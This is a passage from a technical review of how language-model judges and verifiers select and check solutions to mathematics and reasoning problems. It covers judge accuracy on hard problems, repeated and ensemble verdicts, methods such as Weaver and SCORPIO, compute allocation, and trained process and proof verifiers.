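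A judge that accepts only solutions matching its own answer can do worse than a coin toss, which has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct solution and accepts half of the wrong ones, if those are split evenly between the two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on hard language-reasoning questions and explain them this way.

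Stronger solvers made mistakes that were harder to catch. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The weaker solvers more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic errors or never gave an answer. The stronger ones tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

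These results seem to conflict with Hard2Verify, where weak judges accepted too many solutions rather than too few. The likely reason is that on a short-answer problem, a judge with its own answer can reject solutions that disagree with it. With a proof, the judge often has no answer to compare, and a strong solver's well-written argument contains few obvious errors. Solver strength alone would also push the results in this direction. Difficulty can therefore worsen either accept rate, depending on the type of problem and the solver.

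### Where a stronger judge adds little

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more also judged solutions better, but the relationship changed with difficulty. It was nearly linear for problems of medium difficulty, with correlations above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off as solving ability increased. In one group of problems with average solve rates of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged solutions with a balanced accuracy of around 70%.

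Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters, measuring the accuracy of a solution drawn at random from those each judge accepted. GPT-4o did little better than Qwen2.5-7B on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems and with strong solvers. Neither judge helped much in those cases, raising accuracy by at most about 10 points.

Filtering helps little on the easiest problems because solvers make few mistakes there. On the hardest ones, both judges often fail to recognise a correct solution, and with strong solvers both miss most of the errors. Judges helped most with weak and medium solvers on easier problems. On 181 problems with average solve rates of 70% to 80%, filtering with GPT-4o reduced Gemma2-9B's deficit against Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

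Better judges can still help on hard problems. The judges in this comparison were all weak by 2026 standards, and none could solve the hard problems reliably. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps, compared with 15% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The plateau probably occurs only on problems that even the stronger judge often fails to solve. When Zhou and colleagues used two Qwen3 models with long reasoning as judges, errors by strong solvers were still harder to catch, and the judges also caught fewer errors on hard problems than on easy ones.

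### High scores for unsolved problems

The limits that solver and judge share are easiest to see when one model does both jobs. Wu and colleagues built TMAS, a system that repairs solutions over several rounds. In one experiment they used Qwen3-4B-Thinking as both solver and judge, on 50 short-answer olympiad problems from IMO-AnswerBench that the model had solved in at most one of eight attempts. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote eight solutions per problem and judged each one eight times, giving 1 for a complete and correct solution, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

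The mean score was 0.854 on problems the system never solved and 0.744 on problems it solved at least once, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). A high score is therefore not a reliable sign that the model has solved a problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model writes plausible but flawed solutions to problems beyond its ability and then can't find the flaws.

However, this comparison is between problems, while selection is among solutions to the same problem. Suppose all the solutions to problem A are wrong and score 0.85. For problem B, a quarter of the solutions are correct and score 0.90, while the wrong ones score 0.69. Problem B's average is lower than A's, at about 0.74, but the judge ranks every correct solution to B above every wrong one. The published averages are equally consistent with this case and with one where the judge ranks B's wrong solutions above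 its correct ones. They show that the score doesn't identify unsolved problems, but they don't show how well the judge ranks solutions to the same problem.

The scores and the correctness labels also measure different things. The judge's instructions require a rigorous solution, but Wu and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the reference. A solution with the right answer but a gap in its reasoning could deserve a 0.5, which would lower the average for the solved problems even if the judge made no errors.

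Wu and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning to work within TMAS. Afterwards it solved more problems, scores rose in both groups, and the difference fell to 0.056, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.448). The smaller difference is weak evidence that the model became a better judge. The training rewarded correct answers, good use of earlier notes and new approaches, but not accurate verdicts. Some problems must also have moved from the unsolved group to the solved one, so the comparisons before and after training involve different groups. Even after training, the unsolved problems had a slightly higher average score, whereas a judge that could recognise them would score them clearly lower.

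### Judging one's own solutions

If a judge shares the solver's blind spots, a different model might do better. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) with 37 open models on nine sets of tasks, including GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and factual questions. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The main measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. For a single problem, this is the precision ceiling minus the solve rate.

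On average, judging helped least when models judged their own solutions and most when they judged solutions from other model families. Models that were more accurate solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from other models in their family. When the judge and solver came from different families, the judge accepted wrong solutions more often if the two models' solutions were more similar in meaning.

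For the Qwen models, reasoning training reduced the gain from self-judging and increased the gain from judging other families. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model would then find little that the first missed.

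These averages may overstate the advantage of an unrelated judge. A strong judge is also a strong solver, while the other families include many weak solvers, whose errors are easier to catch and whose accuracy has more room to rise. Some of the apparent bias towards familiar reasoning could therefore come from solver strength, which Zhou and colleagues found matters a great deal. A cleaner test would give the same solutions to a related and an unrelated judge of equal ability.

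Hard2Verify comes closer to such a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's, which suggests some preference for its own work. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so those errors seem to have been hard to catch for reasons other than familiarity.

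Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. But their mathematics problems all have short answers, and judging a proof with a subtle gap may be more like checking a factual answer, because the judge needs to know the missing idea to notice that it is missing.

### How closely judging follows solving

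Pandit and colleagues observed that models' ranking as judges on Hard2Verify roughly matches their ability to solve very hard problems. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. It wrote a sound solution in only 6% of its attempts, but as a judge it rejected 59% of flawed solutions and accepted nearly all the sound ones. A model can therefore spot some errors in proofs that it probably couldn't have written itself.

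Knowing the answer to a problem isn't enough to find where someone else's solution goes wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies as judges on those problems differed by about 10 points.

Pandit and colleagues found that, for most problems, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but this test is very easy to pass. A judge that accepts every step agrees with the experts on all the correct steps and none of the wrong ones, so the two shares are equal. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

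When a judge chooses among many attempts, whether it shares the solver's specific mistakes matters more than how strongly their errors correlate overall. Even a somewhat stronger judge is of little use if it accepts a fallacy that appears in most of the solver's attempts. A judge that solves no more problems than the solver can still be useful, provided it fails on different ones.

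## Asking again and asking several judges

A language model acting as judge can give the same solution different verdicts on different runs, because it picks its words partly at random. One remedy is to average its verdicts over many runs, and another is to ask several different judges. But as with the flipped verdicts described earlier, averaging removes only the mistakes that vary from one verdict to the next.

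### Noise and systematic error

Buvanesh and colleagues measure these two kinds of mistake separately. Take one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, and let q be the probability that the judge scores the wrong one at least as high as the correct one. Then

q = q² + q(1 − q).

The q² term is the systematic error (squared bias), and the q(1 − q) term is the noise (variance), which is largest when the judge is as likely to be wrong as right. The average of q over all such pairs is the *ranking error*. It equals 1 minus the within-problem AUROC, except that ties count as full errors.

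Suppose the judge misranks pair A 20% of the time and pair B 90% of the time. The table shows what happens if the judge repeats the comparison independently and the majority decides.

| Comparisons | Error on pair A | Error on pair B | Systematic error, average of both | Noise, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 2% | 99.9% | 49.9% | 1.0% |
| Very many | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

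Using nine comparisons almost always gives the right answer for pair A and the wrong one for pair B. The average error falls only from 55% to 51%, and nearly all of the remaining error is systematic. Averaging scores has much the same effect, because with enough scores the solution that scores higher on average always wins.

The label "systematic" is slightly imprecise because it covers some error that repetition can remove. With one comparison, pair A contributes 4% to the q² column, but repetition removes all of it. This is why the systematic error that Buvanesh and colleagues measured usually fell at first and then levelled off.

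### Repeated scoring of 128 candidates

In their main experiments, Buvanesh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each write 128 solutions per problem and then judge their own solutions. The problems were contest mathematics from HMMT 2025, programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and puzzles from Reasoning Gym. The researchers ran the whole scoring procedure 20 times to estimate q at each budget.

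Noise kept falling with more rounds of scoring. Between 10 and 20 rounds, it dropped by 19% to 28%, while systematic error changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, systematic error made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. If the noise kept following the same trend, systematic error would eventually make up an estimated 91% to 99%.

That last figure is less informative than it sounds, because with endless averaging, any two solutions with different average scores end up in a fixed order. The systematic share therefore approaches 100% for almost any judge, good or bad. The important quantity is the error that remains. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own programs, it still misranked about 23% of the pairs after 20 rounds, and the systematic part was 0.18.

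Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, showed the same pattern. It made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the terminal benchmark described in the first section, and then scored summaries of its attempts. Its selection accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage.

### Scoring random groups together

Buvanesh and colleagues' own method, SCORPIO, shuffles the candidates into random groups of four and has the judge score all four in one call. It then reshuffles, scores again, and averages each candidate's scores over the rounds.

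One HMMT problem shows why this can reduce systematic error. It gives three equations in positive numbers x, y and z and asks for the smallest possible value of xyz. Its two solutions have products 576 and 1/576. GPT-OSS-20B answered 1/576 in 45 of 128 attempts, but 67 attempts gave the same wrong answer, so majority vote fails. The typical mistake was to assume that all three numbers exceed 1.

When the model judged one of these wrong solutions alone, it scored the solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations. When it judged the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a score of 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 evaluations. The presence of both 576 and 1/576 in one group led the judge to check whether numbers below 1 were allowed, and it found the bad assumption.

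This advantage probably shrinks when correct solutions are rare. If 45 of the 128 solutions in the pool are correct, a given wrong one shares its group with at least one correct solution about 73% of the time. If only one is correct, that falls to 2.4%. Wrong solutions that contradict one another might still expose some errors, but the most useful comparison, between a wrong solution and a correct one, would rarely occur.

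Buvanesh and colleagues compared SCORPIO with scoring candidates one at a time and with V1, a method that compares pairs of candidates with similar scores. On contest mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the better alternative. On programming, all three methods peaked at about the same level. SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off 14.3 points below coverage, averaged over both solvers and all three task types.

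Groups of eight reduced noise faster than smaller groups for the same money, but they increased systematic error on the programming tasks, perhaps because eight programs are a lot to compare at once. V1 had more noise but less systematic error on those tasks, presumably because close comparisons are harder but more revealing.

### When a majority of verdicts lowers precision

For judges that only accept or reject, Iyengar derives the exact condition under which asking again does harm. Let t₁ and f₁ be the true and false accept rates of a single verdict, and tₖ and fₖ those of a majority of k verdicts. The majority lowers the precision ceiling if

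fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁,

that is, if it multiplies false accepts by more than it multiplies true accepts.

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of wrong solutions with a probability of 75% each, and the other 40% with a probability of 5% each. A single verdict then accepts 47% of wrong solutions on average. A majority vote over very many verdicts accepts 60%, because it accepts nearly every solution in the first group and almost none in the second. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct solutions and always rejects the other 10%, repetition doesn't change how many correct solutions it accepts. For a solver that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy therefore drops from 56% to 50%.

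Accepting more wrong solutions doesn't always lower the ceiling, however. If the judge instead accepts each correct solution in 60% of calls, a majority vote over many calls accepts all of them. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the vote accepts the same extra wrong solutions.

Iyengar checked the condition on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using published verdicts from eight language-model judges, with each call assigned to a random judge. The test therefore mostly measures whether different judges share mistakes. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. Nine calls lowered the ceiling for 61% of the problems, and accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

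The judges were often wrong about the same answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made independent mistakes at the same average rate, only about 15% would have.

On GPQA, asking the same judges nine times cut their acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. A forecast based on the judges' average accept rates predicted a 10-point gain with 64 candidates, about twice the actual gain, because it didn't account for how those rates change with difficulty. Deciding whether to use repeated verdicts therefore requires labelled examples of the same kind and difficulty as the target problems.

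Wu and colleagues tested repeated checking on harder mathematics using TMAS, the system that repairs solutions over several rounds. They gave each solution 0, 4, 8 or 16 checks on 50 hard IMO-AnswerBench problems and 100 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking in every role. On both sets, TMAS did worst with no checks and best with eight. Sixteen checks were no better than eight and sometimes worse.

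Shared mistakes across checks would explain a plateau, but they are not the only possible cause. TMAS uses another call to the model to summarise the checks as feedback for the next round, rather than counting them as votes. Wu and colleagues suspect that 16 partly repetitive or contradictory checks made that feedback less useful.

### Weaver: estimating reliability from agreement

Several different verifiers could do better than one repeated verifier, but a plain average gives good and bad verifiers equal weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that weights learned from plenty of labels improved on the plain average by up to 11.2 points. With only 1% of the labels, the accuracy of such learned weights fell by about 20% on average. Their system, Weaver, avoids most of the labelling by inferring each verifier's reliability from how often it agrees with the others:

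1. Rescale every verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, then convert them to accept or reject. A labelled sample of about 1% of the questions sets the thresholds.
2. Drop verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, allowing for how common correct solutions are in the sample.
3. Estimate each remaining verifier's true and false accept rates from the pattern of agreement.
4. Combine the verdicts on each candidate into a probability that it is correct, and return the candidate with the highest one.

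Step 3 relies on an equation for each pair of verifiers i and j:

P(both accept) = π·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − π)·fᵢ·fⱼ.

The left side can be computed by counting, without labels. The labelled sample gives π, the share of solutions that are correct. With enough verifiers, the equations for all the pairs determine the unknown rates if most verifiers are better than chance and their mistakes are independent.

In a simple case, half of the solutions are correct, and three verifiers judge 90%, 80% and 60% of solutions correctly, with the same accuracy on correct and incorrect ones. The first and second verifiers agree on 74% of solutions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies produces these three numbers, so the agreement rates alone are enough to calculate each verifier's accuracy.

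Weaver would then give the first verifier the most weight. If that verifier accepts a solution that the other two reject, a simple majority vote would reject the solution, but the odds that it is correct are 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

The table gives the published results for 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. MMLU is the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

| Way of choosing | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU, college level | MMLU-Pro | Average |
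|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the selection gap and slightly beat a single attempt by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that averaged 86.7%. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because Iyengar got 43% on GPQA with the published Weaver scores, no better than the first candidate's accuracy in this table. The two tests may have used different questions or different versions of the scores.

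Weaver's results also depend heavily on which verifiers it drops. On GPQA, accuracy was 52.0% with every verifier kept and 72.7% after dropping both those that rarely accept a solution and those that nearly always do. On MATH-500, accuracy was 93.4% after dropping only the verifiers that rarely accept, and 83.4% after dropping only those that nearly always accept. The best rule differed between benchmarks, so part of the 87.7% may come from settings that happened to suit each one.

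Weaver also takes a lot of compute, because dozens of models with up to 72 billion parameters have to read every candidate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate its combined scores. On GPQA, the smaller model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the total compute per question from about 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) to about 1, nearly all of it for writing the solutions. It cut the compute for verification alone by 99.97%.

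The small model was trained on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested on the rest, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform on harder problems. It is a trained verifier like any other, so someone moving to olympiad problems might have to run the full ensemble again to train a new one.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the full Weaver ensemble also struggled to select correct answers on AIMO problems from 2024, because so few answers were correct. On 72% of those problems, the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten.

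### When a mix repeats the same mistakes

Weaver's independence assumption fails when verifiers share mistakes. If an exact copy of the 60% verifier replaces the 80% one in the three-verifier example, the two copies always agree, so the equations put their accuracy at 100% and lower the estimate for the 90% verifier to 58%. With dozens of verifiers, one duplicate distorts the estimates less, but Weaver still overestimates the accuracy of verifiers that make the same mistakes.

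Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the scores of two verifiers. This can be consistent with a third of wrong MATH-500 answers fooling at least six of eight judges, because a low average over hundreds of pairs can hide a group of judges that make the same mistakes. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers one by one, starting with the most accurate, the gains shrank, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

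Buvanesh and colleagues had two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, judge programs written by Qwen, and measured how much their errors overlapped. The two judges had almost the same systematic error, but 7.7% of the pairs were ranked correctly only by Gemma, and 6.2% only by Qwen. Qwen misranked about 23% of pairs, so both judges must have been wrong on roughly 15%. Even a perfect way of combining them would have fixed only about a third of Qwen's errors.

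Replacing the judge with a more capable one, GPT-OSS-20B, helped more. The ranking error on these programs fell from 0.23 to 0.13, and selection accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. When a good judge is available, using it is therefore better than mixing several equally weak ones.

Several runs of one model can still help if each run overlooks different errors. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues had judges independently list the wrong steps in Hard2Verify's olympiad-level solutions, then discuss their lists and agree on a verdict. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b reached a step F1 of 82.3, 13.0 points above the best single run. Two juries of five different open models gained 10.8 and 15.4 points over their best members but scored slightly lower than the three gpt-oss-120b runs, at 80.2 and 80.8. Adding four other models to GPT-5.4, by far the strongest judge, raised the score only from 83.9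 to 84.4.

The jury of three gpt-oss runs cost $12.35 for the 200 solutions at July 2026 prices, whereas a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7.

How a jury combines its judges' findings matters greatly. A majority vote on each step caught only 38% to 63% of the errors, because judges rarely flagged exactly the same step. Counting a step as wrong if any judge had flagged it gave most of the benefit of discussion, and did better than discussion in two of six juries.

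If the judges' oversights were mostly random, accepting an objection from any run would catch many more wrong steps than taking a majority vote. Suppose each run independently catches a wrong step 60% of the time and flags a correct step 5% of the time. A majority of three runs catches 65% of the wrong steps, while accepting any run's objection catches 94%. However, accepting any objection also raises the false alarm rate on correct steps from 5% for a single run to 14%.

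Those false alarms could lead to worse choices among whole solutions. In the same example, a single run raises no objection to 63% of sound nine-step solutions, but pooling the lists from three runs lowers that to 25%. Wang and colleagues scored their juries on finding wrong steps, so the gains do not show that a jury would select better solutions.

### Dividing a budget between solutions and checks

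Every check uses compute that could have produced part of another solution. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses at equal cost, with versions of one model as both solver and generative verifier. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost as much as

S(1 + λV)

solutions without checks. With λ = 2, checking 8 solutions 32 times each costs as much as writing 520 solutions and taking a majority vote.

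Verification looks much better than it is when the compute used for checking isn't counted. On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 32 checks per solution needed only a quarter as many solutions to match majority vote. When Singhi and colleagues included the checks, it needed eight times as much compute as majority vote to match it. The table gives compute as a multiple of what majority vote used.

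| Model | Trained as a verifier? | Problems | Compute to match the vote | Compute to beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes, on MATH | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes, on MATH | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes, on MATH | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| QwQ-32B | No | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

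When compute is limited, generating more solutions and taking a vote works better than running checks. On MATH, the vote stops improving after about 128 solutions, and beyond that only checks can help. Checks helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain over the vote of up to 30% on MATH level 5.

The AIME 2024 result is evidence that a verifier trained on MATH can be useful on harder problems. However, the contest has only 30 problems and this solver is weak, so nearly doubling its score may mean solving just a few more.

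Singhi and colleagues estimated the best way to split a compute budget between generating solutions and checking them, testing up to 128 solutions and 128 checks per solution on MATH. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, where C is the compute budget, and the best number of checks per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. A budget ten times larger is therefore best spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

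Iyengar tested an adapted version of this rule on new data. It came within 0.05 points of the best allocation on MATH-500 but lost 1.2 points on GPQA. It lost about 12 points in a MATH test with several solvers because, like the fixed rule described earlier, it always picked the strongest solver. Singhi and colleagues designed their rule for a single solver, so the 12-point loss is weaker evidence against the original rule than against the adaptation.

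Using a fixed number of verdicts per candidate did not work well on both benchmarks either. Always using nine lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA. On GPQA, the extra verdicts were useful but left too little of the budget for solutions. Always using one lost 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 on GPQA.

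## Training verifiers that hold up on harder problems

Asking a verifier for more verdicts can't remove a mistake it makes every time, but better training might. Several newly trained verifiers do better on olympiad problems than older ones. However, some of them were trained partly on olympiad problems, so their improvement doesn't show that they are better at judging problems harder than their training data.

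### Solved problems as examples

The process reward model from Zhu and colleagues, which consults similar questions and steps, draws them from problems that already have labelled solutions:

1. The system picks the stored questions that are closest in meaning to the new one.
2. From the solutions to those questions, the system picks steps that resemble the one under review.
3. The verifier reads these examples and the solution so far, then labels the step right or wrong. Its instructions say to ignore examples that don't help.

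The verifier was trained on PRM800K, so ProcessBench's two olympiad sets are a fair test on problems harder than its training data. The table gives F1 scores. The first row shows the older PRM800K verifier from the ProcessBench comparison, which has the same base model.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older PRM800K verifier | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
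| New verifier, no examples | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| New verifier with examples | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the gain grows with difficulty and reaches 13 points on Omni-MATH, but they are comparing the last row of the table with the first. About half of that gain remains when the verifier is given no examples, so that half must come from other differences in training. Adding examples to the same verifier helps most on GSM8K, where it gains 9.0 points, compared with 6.4 on Omni-MATH.

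The examples came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, which contain no olympiad sets, so adding olympiad solutions might help more. The new verifier is much stricter. It found the first error in 53% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, up from 30% for the older one, but accepted only 63% of sound ones, down from 86%. This change raises F1 but might not improve best-of-N results.

### Reasoning and running code before each verdict

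*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier to write an analysis of each step and then a Python script that tests it. The verifier takes in the script's output before it outputs "yes" or "no", and the step's score is the probability of "yes". A script that solved the equation for k = 2 would have shown that the olympiad attempt's claim about roots was false, because it would have found the root −2. A script is less useful when the error is a missing case or an unjustified inference.

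All the training problems came from MATH. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote up to 2,048 solutions to each, and a completer estimated the chance of success before and after every step, using up to 128 completions per step on the hardest problems. Zhao and colleagues labelled a step good if the chance afterwards was at least 0.8 times the chance before. For example, if the chance before a step is 5%, the step is good at 4.5% afterwards and bad at 1%, even though a few completions still succeed. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the analyses and scripts for the verifier to imitate. The researchers then discarded about half of the solutions because their labels disagreed with a judge's, which left 23,000 examples.

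The 7-billion-parameter verifier reached an average F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench with one check per step and 80.5 with eight, compared with 73.5 for the verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels. Most of the gain came from written reasoning:

| What the verifier learned to produce | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A verdict only | 60.0 |
| Code, which the system runs, then a verdict | 69.6 |
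| A written analysis, then a verdict | 78.8 |
| An analysis and code, then a verdict | 80.5 |

The last three rows use eight checks per step. Zhao and colleagues also found that extra checks helped more on harder problems, and that the verifier chose better solutions than other process reward models on AIME 2024.

This is fairly good evidence of transfer from MATH to harder problems, but some of the verifier's skill on olympiad problems may come from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training wasn't limited to MATH problems. The verifier's base model had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and QwQ-32B scores 83.7 on ProcessBench without any verifier training.

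### Learning to choose among candidates together

When a judge scored random groups of candidates together, it caught some mistakes that it missed when it saw one solution at a time. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to make such comparisons. The model reads a problem with 2 to 16 candidate solutions, reasons about them and picks one. Reinforcement learning rewards it when that solution is correct.

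The experiment used 37,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in less than half of its attempts. In each training pool, at least one candidate solution but no more than half were correct. Each test pool had eight candidates, from either Qwen3-1.7B or the stronger Qwen3-8B.

| Contest | Solver | One attempt | Majority vote | Selector before training | Selector after training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
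| AIME 2024 | 1.7B | 45.4% | 63.3% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7B | 37.9% | 52.6% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 1.7B | 25.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 8B | 76.3% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 8B | 69.2% | 76.7% | 72.9% | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 8B | 40.4% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 56.7% |

Training helped in every row, including with a solver whose work the selector had never seen. On HMMT, the trained selector recovered 97% of the oracle gap for the 8B solver but only 40% for the 1.7B solver. The choice was easier with the 8B solver. On the HMMT problems with at least one correct candidate, about 71% of its candidates were correct, compared with about 47% for the 1.7B solver. The higher recovery therefore doesn't mean that the selector judged the 8B solver's work better.

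The experiment tests step shift more than question shift, because the 1.7B model succeeded in 25% to 45% of its attempts at the contest problems and also solved each training problem less than half the time. Every training pool had at least one correct candidate in 16, so the results don't show how the selector would perform if only one candidate in a hundred were correct.

A much faster way to compare candidates is to use the solver's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, feed the activations for all the final answers into one small network, which predicts whether each answer is correct. The network can compare different answers and use the number of candidates that agree on each. Judging 16 solutions this way takes about 0.006 seconds, whereas a language model that reads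 and compares them takes about 130 seconds.

With 64 candidates per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this verifier reached 58.7% on AMC12, a US high-school math contest. The best competitor, the process reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels, reached 55.2%. A version of the verifier trained to see only one candidate at a time lost the advantage, so the advantage came from comparing candidates. The gains were clear only with 16 or more candidates.

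On Omni-MATH, the verifier scored 34.8%, compared with 32.1% for weighted voting with a simpler network that reads one candidate's activations at a time. On one problem, the simpler network gave its highest score to the only correct candidate out of 16, but weighted voting rejected it because no other candidate had the same answer.

Kim and colleagues trained on DeepMath-103K, a set chosen to be challenging, so their olympiad results don't measure transfer from easy problems. The method needs the solver's activations, which companies generally don't offer for closed models. It also needs a final answer, which many proofs don't have.

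### Verifiers for whole proofs

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing transfer directly in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC), a collection of model-written proofs with human grades, and rewarded verdicts that matched the grades. They tested it on 204 proofs from 2025 contests, including the IMO and the US olympiad. Compared with the training set, the problems were harder, fewer of the proofs were correct, and the correct ones came from stronger solvers.

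A second test used solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. Half the solutions to each problem were right. A judge that relies on the topic or on one solver's style can do no better than chance on this test. Each verdict in the table is the majority of five.

| Judge | Accepted proofs that are correct | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Right answers accepted |
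|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC prompt, before training | 23% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| OPC prompt, after training | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |
| Stricter prompt, before training | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |
| Stricter prompt, after training | 50% | 96% | 66% | 23% |

With the OPC prompt, training roughly quadrupled t/f on the contest proofs, a large gain on harder problems. On the short-answer problems, t/f rose only from about 1.5 to 1.7, which is within the noise. Before training, the judge accepted 67% of right answers and 44% of wrong ones. Afterwards it accepted 17% and 10%, so it had become much stricter but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

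Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training taught the judge to notice missing justifications and poor style rather than mathematical errors. The third row supports this, because asking for more rigour worked about as well on proofs as training did. Some rejected solutions with right answers may have had flawed reasoning, but that wouldn't explain why the judge still accepted so many wrong answers relative to right ones.

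Surface features alone can match many of the human grades on OPC. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle, accepts any remaining proof that contains a line of three dashes, and rejects the rest. It agreed with the human grades on 65% of OPC's test proofs, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. Models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote many of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes.

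In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such shortcuts less useful by collecting more varied proofs. They started from olympiad problems, university contests, school exams and student scripts, and had four language models write new proofs, rephrase existing ones or fill in deleted steps. Three models then gave five verdicts on each proof, and only unanimous verdicts became labels. People checked samples from every combination of problem source, writing method and model, and the researchers discarded any combination whose labels too rarely matched the human verdicts. This left 20,904 labelled proofs.

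| Verifier size | Own test set, before training | Own test set, after | OPC, before training | OPC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% | 76.8% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 79.0% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
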